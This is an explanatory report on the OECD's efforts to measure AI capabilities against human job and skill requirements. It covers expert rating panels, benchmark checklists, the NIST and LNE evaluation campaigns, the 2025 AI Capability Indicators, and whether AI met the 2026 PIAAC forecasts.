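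The OECD borrowed a list of 18 capabilities from *A Future that Works*, a 2017 report on automation by the McKinsey Global Institute. Each capability has three levels. For dexterity, Level 1 is handling simple things such as large solid objects, Level 2 includes more delicate ones such as an egg, and Level 3 is high human dexterity. The OECD chose the most relevant capabilities for each task, and the experts rated the level AI had reached in each one and the level a person would need to do the job. A capability counted as met if AI's level was at least as high as the required level, and a task's score was the average share of capabilities met.

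By this measure, AI did not do well in any broad area. It scored lowest on sensing and reasoning about emotions and social situations, and highest on understanding language, recognising known patterns and moving around. Some tasks' scores agreed with the July ratings, but others did not. Kalamova acknowledges that the calculation gives every capability the same weight. If a robot met four of the five requirements for moving a patient but could not lift, it would score 80% on a task it could not do.

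The experts liked the idea of comparing AI with job requirements but found the scales almost unusable. Many of the definitions were vague or misplaced. For producing language, the example at the basic level is "web crawl results", which has more to do with finding information than writing. The printed scales also appear to contain a copying error, because the examples of basic "social and emotional sensing" (detecting objects, light and temperature) are the same as those for ordinary sensory perception. Few of the levels have a concrete example like the egg, and the experts could not tell what "human-level" meant.

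The two questions also did not fit together. Experts were unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or on the particular task, and whether "better" than a person meant faster or more accurate. Some held people to a higher standard in social situations, because customers forgive a machine for being awkward. Many ended up answering "Don't know" to the question about AI.

They asked for clear thresholds, real examples and at least five levels. The project then gave up rating AI on whole occupational tasks. It planned to look for better examples in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which illustrates levels of ability with specific tasks. The OECD used five levels for the nine AI Capability Indicators that it published in 2025. A year later, *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* used those indicators to compare AI with job requirements again. AI came closest to the requirements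 of jobs with routine information processing and administrative work.

### What changed with ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the second round. In later meetings, the experts told the OECD that ChatGPT was more fluent and more sensitive to context than earlier language systems, and that it could imitate complex reasoning. Kalamova writes that these abilities brought within reach some of the language subtasks the experts had called moderately difficult.

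The experts still found that the new models had trouble handling several kinds of input at once, were unreliable at recognising feelings and following complex instructions, and did not consistently produce new ideas. They disagreed about whether the models were aware of the broader goal of a task. In the manual tasks, a better language model did little to solve the problems with hair, dexterity and safety.

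GPT-3.5 had been available since March 2022, so most of the techniques behind ChatGPT already existed when the experts gave their ratings. OpenAI trained the model further for conversation, which may explain part of the improvement. But some of the change probably came from the experts learning more about such models once they could try one themselves.

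## From expert ratings to direct tests, and the forecast for 2026 checked

The OECD had planned to measure AI by surveying experts every few years. By the time it published Volume 2 in 2023, it had begun to look for results from real systems instead.

One reason was the time and money that expert ratings require. In the volume's last chapter, *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, Elliott estimates that probably only several hundred people in the world are qualified to give such ratings, and each test takes them several hours. Baret and colleagues add that maintaining even the small panels would take far more time and money than the project had expected.

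The ratings also did not reflect what the experts agreed on. Baret and colleagues calculated kappa, which measures agreement between raters beyond chance, and it was generally low. Yet in the meetings the experts gave similar accounts of what AI could and could not do. In the pilot, for example, they agreed that systems struggled with questions that mix text and images. They disagreed when they had to turn these views into a rating for a particular question.

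When the experts explained their ratings, they kept citing benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks AI researchers use to compare systems. There are thousands of these, so each expert knew only some of the relevant results, which may explain part of their disagreement. Volume 2 calls a system's test result a direct measure and an expert's opinion an indirect one. Staneva points out that indirect measures ultimately rest on direct ones, which is probably the best argument for switching to direct tests. More money would have bought more ratings, and clearer instructions might have made them agree more, but the ratings would still have been second-hand accounts of benchmark results.

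### Where benchmarks run out

Elliott argues that the OECD still needs experts, because benchmarks exist mainly for tasks that researchers are working on. Nobody tests systems on tasks far beyond their current abilities. Benchmarks appear once systems begin to succeed, and when the problem is solved, researchers lose interest and stop publishing results. Elliott therefore wants to rely on expert judgement for tasks that are clearly too hard or clearly easy for AI, and he expects experts to agree on these. For tasks in between, benchmarks supply the evidence, but experts have to choose among them, explain their limits and combine the results.

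The numeracy ratings give some reason to doubt that experts will agree about easy tasks. Adults find the questions at Level 1 and below easy, but the panel counted only two-thirds of them as solvable by AI. Identifying easy tasks requires knowing which ones are easy for a machine, and the experts disagreed about that. Solved benchmarks are less of a problem than Elliott suggests, since researchers can still run new systems on old tests.

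Unlike PIAAC, most benchmarks include no human scores, and the rest often compare AI with a small sample of people or with specialists. The OECD therefore commissioned experts to work out how to choose good benchmarks, sort them by the ability they test and combine their results into a few measures for comparing AI with people.

### A checklist for AI tests

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, who had both rated AI for the project, drew up a checklist of 18 features by which to judge an AI test. They found no such scheme in AI research and borrowed much of it from American standards for psychological and educational testing. An earlier version, by Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, gives a guiding question for each of three groups of features:

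- Validity: does the test measure what it is meant to measure? Its tasks should be representative, and other skills should not affect the score.
- Consistency: does it measure this effectively, in a way that others can check? The same system should get a similar score if it takes the test again.
- Fairness: does it treat all test takers equally? It should not favour a particular technology or culture.

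ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which a system has to recognise objects, shows how a test can do well in one group and badly in another. The test should be consistent, because every system can get the same photographs and a computer can check the answers. But raters repeatedly judged its coverage to be biased, meaning that the photographs do not fairly represent what the test is supposed to measure. It was also the only test that more than half of the raters considered unfair to some test takers. A system could therefore get the same high score every time and still do worse on objects and settings that the collection covers poorly.

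Four students applied the checklist to 36 tests. All four rated 13 of the tests, and two rated each of the other 23. They judged that about 27% of the tests had biased coverage and that skills other than the one being tested affected the score in about a third. Nearly all the tests used a fixed set of tasks, and only one measured how well AI works with people.

Other skills had the most influence in language tests, because even a simple question about a text can require common sense or factual knowledge. Tests of a general ability had this problem more often than tests of a single task, which is awkward for the OECD because it wanted to compare abilities.

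Cohn and Hernández-Orallo call the checklist relatively reliable, but the students disagreed most about some of the most important features. For each of five features, including coverage and the influence of other skills, they disagreed on between a third and a half of the tests. For coverage, the only options were "biased" and "representative". If each student had chosen between these at random, picking "biased" 27% of the time, they would have disagreed on 39% of the tests with two raters and 71% of those with four, or about half of all 36 tests. Their actual rate of disagreement was lower, but possibly not by much.

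### What NIST and LNE found

Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro describe evaluation campaigns by two public measurement institutes, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE) in France. The organisers of a campaign define a task, give each system the same kind of input and measure the output. Messina and colleagues distinguish tasks that people do at work, such as transcribing speech, from intermediate steps, such as working out who is speaking when. Only the work tasks allow a direct comparison with jobs.

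| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recognising faces in television footage | Over 99% |
| Transcribing speech | 75% to 97% |
| Chatbot for recipes | About 60% on set tasks, under 30% in open conversation |
| Fitting pegs, gears and connectors without human help | Under 20% |
| Placing and connecting loose cables without human help | Under 10% |

Machines did better with language and recognition than with handwork, which fits what the experts had said about vocational tasks. Some of the speech campaigns began in the 1990s, however, so the results do not show the state of AI in 2023. They also depend on the test conditions. The faces, for example, came from well-lit and well-framed television shots.

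The scoring method can affect a result as much as the system does. In translation, the success rate was about 35% when a system had to match a single approved translation, but over 70% when people judged the output. It is also hard to compare such figures with human performance, because in many evaluation campaigns people write the answer key and leave out the cases they are unsure about, so the human score is 100% by definition. A machine that scores 97% may therefore be no worse than a typical person doing the same job.

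Messina and colleagues also applied the 18-feature checklist to eight of the campaigns. The campaigns were closer to real life than the 36 tests but less consistent, probably because the institutes often design them around a particular sponsor's needs.

### From language benchmarks to human ability

Graham, of Trinity College Dublin, tried to combine benchmark results into a comparison with people. For each of 12 areas of language technology, she estimated how well the best systems performed in 2022 and how much language ability a person would need to do the same thing:

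| Level of AI | Below-average ability needed | Average to high ability needed | Specialist ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level or above | Transcribing speech | Answering questions | Translation; searching large collections of documents |
| Advanced | | Working out what "it" refers to; sorting texts into categories | Parsing grammar; marking essays; identifying authors |
| Middle | Open conversation | | Dialogue to complete a task; formally labelling who did what to whom |

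AI often had difficulty with different tasks than people do. Systems translated news, which takes a specialist, at a human level, but were only at the middle level in casual conversation, which almost anyone can manage. For a similar reason, AI's scores on PIAAC did not match any adult level.

The evidence behind the placements varies a lot. It is good for translation, where an annual competition uses new texts each time and judges rate human and machine translations without knowing which is which. For identifying authors, researchers had tested systems mostly on fan fiction, and nobody had measured how well people do. In dialogues meant to complete a task, the best system scored about 71% against 75% for people. Graham still put AI at the middle level for this skill, because the test conversations resembled those the system had trained on. Her caution is reasonable, but it makes the placement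 depend on one expert's judgement as well as on the scores.

Graham wrote her first draft in the summer of 2022. She looked at the field again about a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, and left the levels unchanged. She thought ChatGPT still had trouble applying what it learnt in a conversation, and nobody had independently run the new models on the benchmarks. She also found no benchmark suited to a single system that does many language tasks. Direct measures therefore provided little information about the most important change in the field, while experts who had used ChatGPT were already telling the OECD how much more fluent it was.

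### The scales of 2025

Elliott planned to combine benchmarks with expert judgement in the next stage. Each ability would have a scale, with example tasks to show what each level means. The OECD would pick examples that experts consistently ranked in the same order of difficulty. The scales would extend beyond current AI, at least to the performance of human experts. Small teams of specialists would use benchmark results to decide which levels AI had reached, and other specialists would review their decisions.

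This plan makes better use of experts than the earlier surveys did, because it relies on their knowledge of real systems, about which they largely agreed. It also keeps PISA and PIAAC questions as examples on the scales, accompanied by either expert ratings or results from real systems.

Elliott wanted the scales to help governments decide what to teach. He distinguishes three kinds of ability:

- Basic: reading, writing and simple quantitative reasoning, which nearly everyone learns at school.
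- Professional: advanced reasoning in a field such as medicine or plumbing, which some people learn later.
- Common: understanding speech, moving, handling objects and dealing with people, which children mostly pick up without lessons.

More people will need what schools teach if AI advances fastest in common abilities, but formal education may have to change a great deal if it advances fastest in the other two. Elliott expects many people to lose their place in work only if AI advances quickly in all three. This seems to assume that workers can otherwise move to jobs that depend on abilities AI still lacks.

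The OECD released the resulting AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. They cover nine areas:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, more than 50 experts contributed to this trial version. The OECD lists Cohn among its developers. Each scale runs from basic functions at Level 1 to human-level ability at Level 5. Werner (2025) reports in *OECD Releases Framework to Measure AI Capabilities Against Human Skills* that the systems of the time were between Levels 2 and 3. Later that year, the OECD (2025) published a 245-page technical report that explains the method and responds to a first round of comments from computer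 scientists and policy makers.

Levels described in words avoid the false precision of the earlier percentages. But because there are only five levels, AI can improve a good deal without moving up one, and a single level for all of language hides contrasts like the one Graham found between translation and conversation. The placements can also go out of date quickly. In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to compare AI with job requirements in its AI Exposure Measure, so an outdated level would distort that comparison.

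### Can AI now solve all of PIAAC?

In 2021 the experts forecast that AI would be able to solve every literacy and numeracy question in PIAAC by 2026. Giving the 113 questions to a current model would check this directly, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The only figures for AI on PIAAC are still the experts' ratings, so any verdict on the forecast has to be inferred from other tests.

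For literacy, the closest evidence comes from PISA. In *Putting AI to the test* (2023), the OECD compared OpenAI's models with 15-year-old students. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did better than the average student in reading and science but worse in mathematics. So three years before the forecast fell due, a general model not built for PISA was already ahead of the average student on a similar reading test. Given the progress since then, the literacy forecast was very probably right.

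The pilot's forecast that AI would solve only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026 was almost certainly much too low. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025. Tier 4 problems are far harder than anything in PIAAC, where even the difficult questions require little beyond school mathematics.

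But PIAAC's numeracy test also requires test-takers to find the right numbers in tables, charts, maps and photographs, and a high score on FrontierMath is no evidence that a model can do this. Graham notes that GPT-4 could already take images as well as text as input, so a single model can at least attempt every format in the test. Current models can probably handle the salesperson's mileage log and most of the charts. The picture of packaged bottles is less certain, because a model that misses a half-hidden bottle will get the wrong answer however good it is at mathematics. The numeracy forecast was therefore probably right for most of the test, but the evidence that AI can answer all of the questions is weaker than it is for literacy.

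A real system could also score below 100% without proving the experts wrong, because they had voted on each question separately and did not predict that one system would answer them all correctly. A single misread picture among the 56 numeracy questions would lower its score to 98%.

AI companies have since built general models that nobody designed for PIAAC. These are much closer to what the pessimists on the 2021 panel had in mind than to the narrow systems the optimists would have accepted. Whether they meet the pessimists' standard depends on how well they answer unfamiliar versions of the questions.

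The OECD could settle most of this by privately testing several current models on PIAAC and on altered versions of its questions, such as a mileage log with its columns swapped. NIST already runs similar tests in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, where researchers submit models to a closed test environment with data that the models should not have seen in training. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the programme is starting with image analysis, the part of the numeracy test most in doubt.
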